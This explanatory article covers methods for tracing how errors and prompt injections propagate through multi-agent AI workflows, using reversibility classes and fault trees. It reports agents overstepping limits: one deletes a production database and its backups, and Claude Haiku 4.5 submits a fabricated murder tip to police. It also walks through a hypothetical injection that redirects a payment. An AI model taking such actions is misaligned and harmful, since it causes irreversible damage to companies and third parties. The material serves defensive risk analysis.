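# Stage-wise propagation analysis: tracing where failures of AI agents become irreversible

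## What can become irreversible when an agent works in many steps

Stage-wise propagation analysis is a family of methods for tracing how far a mistake or an attack spreads through an AI agent's work, after which step nobody can catch or repair it, and where a check would stop it with the least effort. The methods suit long tasks in which a false fact or a hostile instruction enters early and causes damage much later. There is no standard procedure. Analysts combine older techniques, and the terminology still varies between studies.

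An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software gives the model a task, and the model replies with text or a request to use a tool. The software carries out any request and shows the model the result. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or reaches its step limit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and counts it as part of the agent, since it also builds up what the model sees, keeps track of state and schedules checks.

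A tool call is a model's request to use a tool. Calls to read a web page and to send money look much the same in the model's output, because each consists of a tool's name and a few arguments. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) contrasts an agent's mistakes with those of a chatbot, which a user can notice and discard without anything outside the conversation having changed. But a deleted record or a triggered payment stays as it is, whatever the model writes next.

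Agents that divide a job can pass information through shared memory, a store that one agent writes to and another reads later. It is often just a list of named entries. A trace is the record of the whole run. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 traces of failed runs to test methods of diagnosis. For each step, they recorded which agent acted, everything it had in front of it, what it produced and, where available, the raw log of its tool calls. The inputs matter as much as the outputs because a strange payment draft can look like the drafting agent's own mistake when the error was in the summary it worked from.

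### An invoice passes through two agents

In a hypothetical example, a company uses two agents to help pay its suppliers. Agent A opens a supplier's PDF and writes a summary to shared memory, listing who wants money, how much, and to which bank account. Agent B reads the summary and drafts a payment. A payment rule, which is ordinary code with no language model, checks the draft and either blocks it or passes it to the bank. The bank holds the payment for a cancellation period and then settles it.

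Suppose the PDF contains a line of white text on a white background, invisible to a human reader, that tells any AI system processing the file to record a different account number. This is a prompt injection, which *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) defines as adversarial instructions embedded in data that an agent processes. It works because the user's instructions and the supplier's text both reach the model as text, and the model may follow either one as readily as the other. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a boundary between data that informs a decision and authority that permits an effect. They list three routes across it: content the agent retrieves, memory poisoned earlier, and the tools themselves. In the invoice workflow, agent A retrieves the planted line as content. If A copies it, agent B receives the same line as memory, without the sender's name.

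All of this can happen without an attacker. Agent A can misread a digit, or a clerk at the supplier can type last year's account number. "Corrupted input" covers both attacks and honest mistakes, because both have to pass through the same summary, draft and payment rule before any money goes to the wrong account. The checks that catch them can differ, though, since a filter that looks for suspicious instructions will miss a wrong digit.

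### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable computer systems have long distinguished between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the paper that most later work cites, defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. An attack is an external fault, and it can do harm only if the system already has a weakness that lets it in.

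In the invoice workflow, the planted line is the fault, and agent A's readiness to act on text in a document is the weakness. The wrong account number in shared memory is the error. The failure comes when the money reaches the wrong account. If the boundary is drawn around agent A alone, A fails as soon as it delivers a false summary. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this by treating one component's failure as an external fault for the next component that relies on it, so the chain starts again inside agent B.

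Many errors never become failures. The bad entry may sit in a part of the state that nobody uses, something may overwrite it in time, or the system may hold the same information twice. If agent B takes account numbers from the company's own supplier register and uses the summary only for the amount, the false number in memory has no effect. The designers may not have intended the register as a protection. Avižienis and colleagues call this unintentional redundancy and remark that it is hard to build a system without any. Propagation needs to be measured because the presence of an error is only weak evidence that harm will follow.

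Agents add a difficulty that came up less often in the classical theory. A conventional integrity check confirms that nobody has altered a stored item since it was saved, so the false account number passes. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent's state as partly semantic, meaning that an unaltered item can still be wrong, depending on where it came from and what it means. Terminology also differs. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, uses "error" for a step that goes wrong, while Avižienis and colleagues would use it for the bad state that the step leaves behind.

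### What a final score leaves out

Suppose testers plant the line in a hundred PDFs and the attacker's account receives nothing. The attack success rate is zero, but three different systems could have produced that result. Agent A may have left the line out of every summary. Agent A may have copied it and agent B refused to act on it. Or agent A may have copied it and agent B acted on it, but the payment rule blocked all hundred drafts. Wang uses this argument, about a similar chain of two agents, to explain why testers should record where each injection stops.

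What needs repair depends on where the attack was stopped. If agent A drops the line, agent B never receives it, so nobody knows what B would do. If the company later replaces A with a cheaper model, the attack may succeed in a way the tests did not reveal. If agent B refuses the instruction, the planted text is still in shared memory, where any other agent can read it, so the sensible repair is to filter what enters the memory. If only the payment rule stopped the attack, both agents follow strangers' instructions, and a single piece of code is all that prevents the payment.

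Scores that count completed tasks have a related defect. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Kapoor and colleagues' observation that graders for web agents give the same zero to an agent that stops before acting and to one that leaks the user's credit card. An agent can also score well despite causing harm. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a customer service department in which several agents may each grant a credit within their own limit. The customer's request can go through even though the credits together exceed what the company allows.

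For this reason Ma and colleagues record separately, for each run, whether something went wrong along the way, whether it became a real violation, whether a later step stopped it, whether it reached the final decision or the outside world, and whether the task got done. One of their simulated workflows passes the status of a discount from a meeting through several records to an email for the customer. In 96 cases false information appeared at one of these handoffs, and in 60 of them the workflow stopped it before it reached the customer. Someone who read only the final emails could not have told those 60 from runs in which every handoff was correct. There is no reason to expect the same proportion in another workflow.

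### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People who write about agents use "irreversible" for three largely unrelated things: an effect in the world that nobody can undo, a run that can no longer succeed, and a corruption that no remaining check will catch.

The commit is the moment after which the system can no longer withdraw an action's effect. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly: someone recorded that state in full, whoever is acting already has the power to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A settled payment meets only the first condition, since the company has an exact record of its old balance. The remaining option is compensation, a second action that offsets the first, such as a refund. Compensation is of limited use after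 a disclosure, because people who have read the information can't be made to forget it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives an example in which a rollback can restore a code repository, but a message the agent sent stays public.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 publicly reported incidents. In one, a coding agent on a routine task deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with every volume-level backup, in about nine seconds. That was too fast for anyone to intervene, but whether the data was permanently lost depends on what copies existed elsewhere. Another agent, trying out a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not put the person back. The earlier state was known, but the agent lacked the power to restore it. Incidents from public repositories show that such failures happen, but they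 can't be used to determine how often.

An agent may reach a point where its run can no longer succeed, even if it has changed nothing outside the run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) locates this point by restarting the agent many times from a given step of a failed run, with the number of steps it had left, and counting how often it succeeds. The point of no return is the step after which the chance of success stays close to zero. It depends on the agent and its step budget, so a person who took over at the same step might finish the task without trouble.

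Zhao and colleagues work from annotated traces and make a weaker claim. They call an error unrecoverable if they never saw the agent recover from it. In their example run, the agent makes the decisive mistake at step 4 and loses its last chance to repair it at step 7. The first visible sign of trouble appears at step 14, seven steps after that chance has passed. A run can be unrecoverable in this sense without affecting anything outside it. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model label 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and it labelled none of them as having external impact. The tasks were question answering and programming in closed test environments, where a failed run can be deleted and started again.

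**A corruption can become irreversible when no remaining check will catch it.** When this happens depends on how people have arranged the work. The last catchable step is the last one at which an existing check could still stop the harm in time. Chen and colleagues apply much the same idea to failed tasks. If one agent invents a fact and a later verifier is supposed to catch it, they treat the run as recoverable until the verifier misses it, and assign the failure to the verifier's step. The timing of a check matters as much as its quality. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that if deploying software makes an action irreversible, a later check can only document the result.

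Evidence in the trace that contradicts an error helps only if a person, rule or model detects it and can stop the work. In 68 of the 95 runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the trace contained such evidence before the failure became visible, but agents acted on it in only seven. No human checked the labels, so these counts should be treated as rough, though the point does not depend on the exact figures.

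In the invoice example, the point of no return, the last catchable step and the commit can come at very different times. Suppose that agent B works only from the summary and never opens the PDF, and that the payment rule can block a draft but cannot correct it. The run passes its point of no return when agent A writes the false account number to shared memory. After that, the agents will not pay the supplier, because even blocking the payment leaves the supplier without the money. The last catchable step comes later, at the payment rule, if nobody checks payments once they are with the bank. The commit comes later still, when the cancellation period ends. Between the rule and the commit, the company could cancel the payment but has no reason to. If an accountant starts reviewing pending payments each afternoon, the last catchable step moves into that period, but the other two do not move.

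The order is not fixed either. Suppose the planted line asks agent A to email the company's price list to an outside address, and A does so before writing a correct summary. The disclosure commits immediately, with no check before it. The supplier still receives the right sum in the right account, so the run has no point of no return, and a test that looked only at the payment would record a success.

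### Where the methods come from

Fault trees come from safety engineering, where analysts work backward from the accident they want to prevent to the combinations of basic faults that would cause it. Taint tracking comes from software security. A program labels untrusted data, passes the label to anything derived from that data, and raises an alarm when labeled data reaches a sensitive operation. The kill chain comes from network defense, where analysts describe an intrusion as a series of stages that the attacker must complete. Wang's canary study applies this idea to prompt injection. The evaluation of agent traces is the newest of the four methods. Researchers read or replay recorded runs to identify which agent, and which of its steps, determined the failure.

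## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

To find where a workflow's effects become irreversible, an analyst lists every action the agent can take and works out what it would take to undo each one. The list has to include actions nobody wants from the agent, because a planted instruction can call for any tool the agent can use. For example, if agent A in the invoice workflow has an email tool, the list should include sending email, even though nobody asked the agent to do that.

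### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes by what recovery would take if the call succeeds as requested. Their scheme does not cover tools that malfunction.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state, before any outsider has seen or used the new one | Act, then notify someone |
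| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited, predictable cost | Ask a person, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No action would be enough | Never act without explicit permission |

R3 also covers changes to access rights, credentials, availability and physical state. The line between R1 and R2 is stricter than it looks. In one database test, creating a table with automatic numbering and then deleting it left behind an empty bookkeeping table. This table is harmless, but the database is not exactly as it was, so the action belongs in R2.

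An action's class depends on both the tool and how the agent uses it. A tool that runs any database query can read one row or delete a million. Waghmare and Sufi give each tool a base class for the broadest effect it can have, then write rules that lower the class for narrower uses. Their classifier is ordinary code with no language model in it, and it applies the first rule that matches. If no rule matches, the action keeps the tool's base class. A tool with no record gets R4 unless the operator trusts the provider's description of it. A rule that lowers the class has to describe a form known to be safe. Checking for alarming words is not enough, because a query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, can still call a function that changes data.

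By default, a gate then prompts a person before any R2, R3 or R4 call. It makes no decision about R0 and R1 calls, so any permissions the agent's software already enforces still apply. An operator can lower a private file edit to R1 by arranging for a copy to exist before the edit and stating how to restore the file and how long the copy will last. The operator must make the copy, since the classifier only requires confirmation that one exists. If the copy fails, the edit goes back to its original class. A saved copy can't lower the class of a payment or a disclosure.

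An optional session guard also accounts for what the agent has already read. Once the agent has read data, the guard treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. The guard would have paused all 29, while a rule that only distinguishes reading from writing would have paused 18. The guard catches the other 11 only because it treats a web request as a possible way to leak data. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have requested approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule.

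### How far to trust the labels

Many tools already come with some labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a provider mark a tool as read-only, as destructive, or as "open-world", meaning it interacts with things outside a closed system. These annotations don't specify whether an inverse action exists, who has the authority to perform it or what it would cost. Waghmare and Sufi translate read-only tools into R0 and open-world tools that aren't read-only into R4. Of the remaining tools, destructive ones become R3 and the others R1. No tool is translated into R2, so the translation leaves out compensation entirely.

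Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and found comparable annotations for 481. The annotations matched their labels for 363 tools, gave a higher class for 85 and gave a lower one for 33. Ten tools they had put in R4 were annotated as read-only. Judged by their labels, an operator who relied on the annotations would have let the agent use 20 tools without necessary approval and required approval unnecessarily for another 41.

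Those labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with help from an AI system. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, so neither set is a reliable standard for judging the other. Only 75 of the 148 reviewed ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. The sample included all 31 tools with a draft label of R1, and the review kept only one of them at R1. Some of the disagreement was over whether to assume that an outsider might have seen the change. R1 labels deserve the most suspicion because R1 is the highest class in which the suggested policy lets an agent change something without asking first.

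### Undoing a command is not undoing its consequences

Deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it, so Waghmare and Sufi put any action intended to deliver content to outsiders in R4, even if the tool has a delete function.

Restoration can also do damage. In the file tests, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it, and in its current state, removed the agent's change and kept the second writer's. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

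Similarly, in a database, an agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state. Comparing the database before and after would have shown a perfect recovery, even though the other person's row was lost. In Git, the version-control tool that most programmers use, an agent made a commit (a saved version of the code) and a colleague then added another. The standard command for undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk.

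Even closing a browser tab can't be classed as simply reversible or irreversible, because the result depends on the browser and on what the tab contains. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed tab, an unsaved draft in a plain text box came back in their Chromium and Firefox setups but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

These small tests were chosen to probe particular claims. They used artificial files, and no two people wrote at the same time. They are good evidence that a given undo command doesn't always work, but they don't show how often recovery fails in real offices. They also suggest that recovery gets harder the longer a bad edit goes unnoticed, because more legitimate work is built on it. An action that was R1 in the morning may need a person to sort it out by the afternoon.

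### Compensation and what it costs

Compensation comes from database research. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed "sagas" for long transactions that would delay other users if they locked the data until they finished. A saga is a series of short transactions that commit one at a time, each with a compensating transaction prepared for it. If the fourth fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. Other users may have acted on the intermediate results by then, so compensation aims to reach an acceptable state, not necessarily the original one. For example, canceling a seat reservation frees the seat, but a customer who found the flight full may have already booked elsewhere.

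*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies this thinking to agents, using four classes: actions that change nothing, actions with an exact inverse, compensable actions, and irreversible actions. It calls the first class "idempotent", which is confusing because programmers normally use that word for any action that has the same effect whether it is done once or twice, such as switching a light to "on". The scheme has no separate class for recovery that needs a person, which is the core of R3.

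The two schemes also differ on email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi would put a message to an outsider in R4. The right category depends on what the message contained, because a correction fixes a wrong meeting time but not a leaked price list.

Zhai and colleagues focus mainly on users who change their minds halfway through a task. They separate what the agent knows from what it has done to the world. Software can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier point, but it can't always undo the agent's actions. If a finished action conflicts with the new instructions and is compensable, someone has to bear the expense of compensating for it. If it is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it means a better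 model or planner can't remove either problem once the action has happened. Developers can reduce these problems by, for example, adding a cancel function to a tool or moving the irreversible steps to the end.

They also state that the expected number of actions with an unavoidable cost in a run of n actions is at least (1 − ρ)n, where ρ is the share of the available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. If nine of an agent's ten tools are safe in this sense, ρ = 0.9, and the lower bound for 20 actions is (1 − 0.9) × 20 = 2.

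ρ counts tools, but the bound is about calls. An agent that reads nineteen files and sends one email falls below the bound, and an agent that uses its one payment tool twenty times is far above it. The formula works if the agent calls its tools about equally often, which few agents do. The cost also arises only when the action turns out to conflict with what the user wants. Counting the compensable and irreversible calls in recorded traces would give a better estimate, but requires running the agent first.

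Zhai and colleagues propose recovering by going back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, this matched the quality of starting over while discarding 14.6 times fewer steps. After a corrupted input, however, this method would not go back far enough. If agent B pays the wrong account and someone rewinds the run to just before the payment, the false account number is still in shared memory, and B will probably draft the same payment again. The rewind has to go back to before the number entered the workflow.

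### A restored agent may pay twice

Many agent frameworks, the software on which developers build agents, can save a snapshot of a run and return to it after a crash or a mistake. The snapshot holds the agent's state but not outside records such as a bank's, so returning to a snapshot from before a payment erases the agent's record of the payment without reversing the payment itself.

Payment services normally prevent accidental repeats by requiring a unique reference for each request and ignoring a second request with the same one. Conventional programs can resend the identical request, but *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model writes its request afresh and may invent a new reference, which makes the repeat look like a new payment. In a test with a simulated bank and a snapshot taken just before the transfer, all ten restored runs paid twice, while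 none of the ten runs without a restore did. The test demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. An outsider who can make the agent crash after a payment could also cause a repeat deliberately.

Approvals have the same weakness. A restored agent can still hold a single-use approval that it has already used. In both attempts, a server that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again for a different action. A server that kept its own list of used approvals rejected it.

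Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy: a log of irreversible calls that survives the restore. When the restored agent makes a call, the software compares it with the log. If the call has the same purpose as a logged one, the agent gets the recorded answer and no second payment goes out. If something important differs, such as the recipient, the software blocks the call until the run explicitly continues as a new branch. A language model makes the comparison, so it can be wrong or an attacker can fool it. Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but not the remedy.

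Repeats can happen without a language model rewriting anything. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks with fixed test programs and found that "resume" means different things in different frameworks. LangGraph did not repeat recorded work after a pause for human approval, but it did after a crash. CrewAI reran finished steps, contrary to its documentation. LlamaIndex Workflows repeats some work by design, and its documentation includes a warning that developers should prepare for this. A developer who moves a payment workflow from one framework to another may get no warning that the rules for repeating steps have changed.

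Khan also sent one human approval to several processes at once. In most configurations, every process ran the approved action, so one approval could release a payment several times. Khan fixed this by requiring each process to claim the approval in a shared record before acting, so that the software allowed one process to proceed and refused the rest. Khan does not estimate how common any of these faults are in deployed systems, and the results apply to specific software versions from the summer of 2026.

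A partial defense in the invoice workflow is to have ordinary code, rather than the model, derive the reference from the supplier and invoice number. A restored agent then sends the same reference as before, so the bank can recognize the repeat.

### A false tip that nobody noticed

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was a police page with a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

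To prevent harm, the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's report. They did not rule out submitting forms. A ban on destructive actions is easy to read as allowing a false tip, because a tip destroys nothing. Sorting by reversibility catches the problem because submitting the form delivers content to an outsider, which is R4 whatever the content is.

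According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28 and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. The police had not known about the tip. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, and called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among several kinds of unintended action and describes the impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

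The impact was small because the tip ended up as spam, which was luck and not something the test's designers had arranged. The action took effect as soon as the model submitted the form, and the evidence then sat in a log for ten weeks before anyone acted on it. If a detective had followed up on the tip, deleting it later would not have recovered the detective's time or undone anything the detective had said to a witness or the victim's family.

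### The invoice workflow, action by action

The two schemes classify the actions in the invoice example roughly as follows. The last row is the planted request to email the company's price list.

| Action | R-class | Class in the four-part scheme | What the class depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A opens the PDF | R0 | No change | Opening the file must not trigger anything else |
| Agent A writes the summary to shared memory | R1 | Exact inverse | The memory must keep earlier versions |
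| Agent B reads the summary | R0 | No change | Reading must not trigger anything else |
| Agent B drafts the payment | R1 | Exact inverse | The draft must stay inside the company |
| The payment rule passes the draft to the bank | R2 to R4 | Compensable, then irreversible | Who can cancel, and whether anyone will notice in time |
| Agent A emails the price list to an outsider | R4 | Irreversible | Nothing, once the message has gone |

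Passing the draft to the bank is the hardest step to classify. R2 is reasonable if the workflow includes a cancel function and something that would prompt its use. If only an employee can cancel, the class is R3 because recovery needs a person. If nobody checks payments during the cancellation period, the right to cancel is of little use, and money that reaches a thief may be impossible to recover. A cautious analyst would therefore assign R4 until someone has shown that wrong payments are canceled in time.

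The low classes higher up the table do not mean that those actions are safe. The false account number passes through four actions rated R0 or R1 before it reaches one with an effect outside the company. A gate that requires approval only from R2 upward would first involve a person when the draft is ready for the bank. That person would see a normal-looking payment request with a plausible account number, and would have to check the supplier register to discover that the number is false.

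## Mapping the paths to failure with a fault tree

Rating actions one at a time shows which can do lasting harm, but not what has to go wrong first. In the invoice workflow, money reaches the wrong account only if a false number enters, survives the summary and the draft, passes the payment rule and goes unnoticed at the bank. A fault tree shows such combinations in one diagram, which an analyst can use to calculate how likely they are.

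According to *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Bell Laboratories introduced fault tree analysis in 1962 and Boeing developed it into a practical tool for aerospace. The standard text is the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published after several years of teaching the method to its staff and contractors.

The analyst starts from one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and asks what would immediately cause it. The analyst then asks the same about each cause until reaching basic events that need no further breakdown. Gates connect the levels. An event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while an event above an OR gate needs only one of them. Vesely and colleagues stress that a tree covers only its own top event and only the causes the analyst found credible. The tree for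 a misdirected payment therefore leaves out the emailed price list, which needs its own tree.

### The tree for a misdirected payment

Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA's update of the method, advise analysts to "think small" and move down one immediate cause at a time. An analyst who jumped from the lost money straight to the planted line in the PDF would overlook that someone could also change the record in shared memory directly. With that path included, the tree looks like this:

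- **A payment to the wrong account settles** (AND)
  - Nobody cancels the payment in time: 0.9
  - The payment rule lets the draft through: 0.8
  - Agent B adopts the false number in its draft: 0.5
  - Shared memory holds a false number (OR)
    - Something corrupts the memory record directly: 0.001
    - The false number comes from the PDF (AND)
      - The PDF contains the corruption: 0.01
      - Agent A's summary keeps it: 0.4

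The probabilities are invented. Corruption can enter through the PDF or through memory, and each of these has a probability per invoice. The other four probabilities are conditional on the corruption having got that far. For example, 0.8 means that the payment rule lets through 80% of the drafts that contain a false number. Stamatelatos and colleagues treat a fuel explosion the same way: a leak occurs, it is large enough to explode given that it occurred, and it meets a spark given both. If every number is conditional on the steps before it, multiplying them is correct even when the steps influence each other. Testers can estimate these numbers by following marked injections through the workflow.

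### From the tree to a number

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. If any event in the set fails to occur, that combination does no harm. To find the cut sets, the analyst writes AND as multiplication and OR as addition, then multiplies out the brackets. With P for the corrupted PDF, S for the summary, M for the direct corruption of memory, D for the draft, R for the payment rule and N for the missing cancellation:

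T = D · R · N · (M + P · S) = (M · D · R · N) + (P · S · D · R · N)

So there are two cut sets, one for each way in:

- PDF path: 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.00144
- Memory path: 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.00036

Adding the two paths' probabilities gives 0.0018, or 18 losses in 10,000 invoices. This sum counts an invoice twice if both paths corrupt it, so the exact figure is slightly lower, about 0.001799. Using the simple sum is called the rare-event approximation. Vesely and colleagues put its error within 10% when the total is below 0.1, and any error slightly overstates the risk.

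Some habits from hardware engineering don't carry over to AI agents. Engineers often rank cut sets by size, because if each part fails once in a thousand uses, two parts fail together only once in a million. They may even discard sets of more than two or three events to save computing time. That would discard every cut set in the invoice tree, since they have four and five events. Size is also a bad guide to likelihood here, because the five-event path is four times as likely as the four-event one. The tree meets the common design rule that no single failure may bring down the system, but this gives little protection because each of the later steps lets through at least 40% of the corruption that reaches it.

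### Which step matters most

Importance measures rank the basic events. Vesely and colleagues add up the probabilities of the cut sets that contain an event and divide by the total for all cut sets. Stamatelatos and colleagues call the result Fussell–Vesely importance. They also describe Birnbaum importance, which is the probability of the top event if the basic event is certain, minus the probability of the top event if the basic event is impossible.

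| Basic event | Probability | Fussell–Vesely | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF contains the corruption | 0.01 | 80% | 0.144 |
| Memory record corrupted directly | 0.001 | 20% | 0.36 |
| Summary keeps the corruption | 0.4 | 80% | 0.0036 |
| Agent B adopts it | 0.5 | 100% | 0.0036 |
| Payment rule lets it through | 0.8 | 100% | 0.00225 |
| Nobody cancels in time | 0.9 | 100% | 0.002 |

About 80% of the risk passes through the summary step and all of it through the drafting step, yet the two steps have the same Birnbaum importance. The total risk would be 0.00396 if the summary always kept the corruption and 0.00036, from the memory path, if it never did, a difference of 0.0036. For the drafting step, the total would be 0.0036 if agent B always adopted the false number and zero if it never did, which is also a difference of 0.0036. The two values match only because of the numbers chosen here.

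The measures disagree because Birnbaum importance depends only on the rest of the tree and ignores how likely the event itself is. Haugen and Rausand suggest in *Risk Assessment* that this may be a weakness. Multiplying Birnbaum importance by the event's own probability and dividing by the total gives Fussell–Vesely importance, which is 0.0036 × 0.4 / 0.0018 = 0.8 for the summary and 0.0036 × 0.5 / 0.0018 = 1 for the draft.

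The two measures apply to different kinds of improvement. Lowering either agent's rate by ten percentage points prevents 3.6 losses in 10,000 invoices, so their Birnbaum values are equal. Making the summary perfect prevents 14.4 losses, while making the draft perfect prevents all 18. Birnbaum importance is more useful to a team that can only adjust a prompt, and Fussell–Vesely is more useful to a team that could replace a step with reliable code. Neither measure includes the cost of the change. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* lists Fussell–Vesely among the commonly used measures and Birnbaum as one used occasionally.

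### Agents that fail together

In a common-cause failure, a single cause produces several failures at once, such as when an operator miscalibrates every sensor in a plant. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a system with three redundant parts that fails only if all three do. If each part fails once in a thousand uses and the failures are independent, the system fails once in a billion uses. If 1% of each part's failures come from a cause that disables all three, the system fails about once in a hundred thousand uses, or ten thousand times as often.

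Agents that run on the same language model are obvious candidates for this kind of failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the vulnerability of agents built on similar models to the same inputs. In the invoice workflow, wording that gets agent A to copy a planted line may also get agent B to act on it.

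The tree may not reflect this if testers obtained the 0.5 for agent B by giving it corrupted summaries they had written themselves. In real runs, B sees only the corruption that has already got past A. If the same wording misleads both agents, B may adopt far more than half of it. In the extreme case, B adopts all of it, so the probability of the PDF path doubles to 0.00288 and the expected losses rise from 18 to about 32 in 10,000 invoices. Testing the two agents together would have revealed this, because the measured rate for B would include the dependence.

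The same problem can make a second reviewer much less useful. Suppose the company adds a reviewing agent that missed 10% of bad drafts when tested separately. At that rate, losses would fall from 18 to about 2. But if the reviewer runs on the same model as agent B and misses half of the drafts that B got wrong, 9 losses remain.

Vesely and colleagues look for common causes by tagging each basic event with attributes such as its manufacturer and location, then picking out cut sets whose events all share a tag. For agents, useful tags would include the underlying model and the memory store. But requiring every event in the set to share a tag is too strict here, because it would miss the invoice tree, where the payment rule contains no language model. A weakness shared by just the two agents is serious in that tree, since the payment rule and the cancellation period let through 80% and 90% of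 what reaches them.

Reid and colleagues wrote for organizations that control all the agents involved, and they exclude adversarial settings. Besides monoculture collapse, they name five other ways in which such systems fail:

- one agent's unreliable work spreads through the others
- messages between agents lose or distort information
- agents reinforce each other's errors when they should judge independently, which the report calls conformity bias
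- agents make wrong assumptions about what other agents know or intend
- agents pursue individually sensible goals that add up to a bad result

Using a different model for the reviewer should help against monoculture collapse, but it may do little about conformity bias if the reviewer still sees the drafter's confident explanation.

Reid and colleagues propose analyzing these failures through staged tests that start in simulation and gradually allow more exposure to real harm. They recommend combining the results with data from actual use, comparisons against a baseline, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. No single test is decisive, because researchers still understand too little about how language models behave. Reid and colleagues let the organization decide how severe a failure is and how to treat it, since both depend on the deployment. An analyst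 could use their list to decide which dependencies belong in a fault tree, but would have to get the probabilities from the organization's own tests.

### Where agents strain the method

Vesely and colleagues define a system as a "deterministic entity" made up of discrete elements, meaning that an analyst can identify the system and its parts. A pump stays where engineers installed it, but an agent chooses its next step while it runs, so it may take a route that isn't in the tree. The invoice workflow mostly avoids this problem because its designers fixed the order of the steps. For a freer agent, the analyst can build the tree around boundaries that every route must cross, such as the single tool that sends payments. This is much harder for a coding agent with a command line, which has many ways to produce the same effect.

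Fault trees also can't contain loops, because an event can't be its own cause. Stamatelatos and colleagues cut loops by counting only the failures that begin inside each part. With agents, however, a retry changes the probabilities as well as the diagram. If agent B may redraft a blocked payment twice, and each version independently has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. The payment rule then stops fewer than one bad payment in a hundred, compared with one in five without retries.

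An event tree often shows a sequence better than a fault tree does. It runs forward from a starting fault and branches wherever something could stop the fault. Out of 10,000 invoices, 100 have a corrupted PDF. On average, the summary stops 60 of these, agent B stops 20, the payment rule stops 4 and cancellation stops 1.6, leaving 14.4 losses. The analyst still has to know the branches in advance.

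Dynamic fault trees add gates for cases where the order of events changes the outcome. For example, the failure of a switch that activates a backup unit matters only if the switch breaks before the main unit does. Likewise, correcting the false record in memory prevents the bad draft only if the correction arrives before agent B reads the record. Software solves these trees by converting each one into a Markov model, which lists the states the system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. These models can grow very large, and they need even more data than an ordinary tree.

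**Getting failure data may be the biggest difficulty.** The 1981 handbook has a table of typical failure rates for pumps, valves and relays. No comparable table exists for agents, and a rate measured with one model may not hold for its replacement. If the workflow stays the same, though, the cut sets do too, and the analyst only has to re-estimate the rates from new traces.

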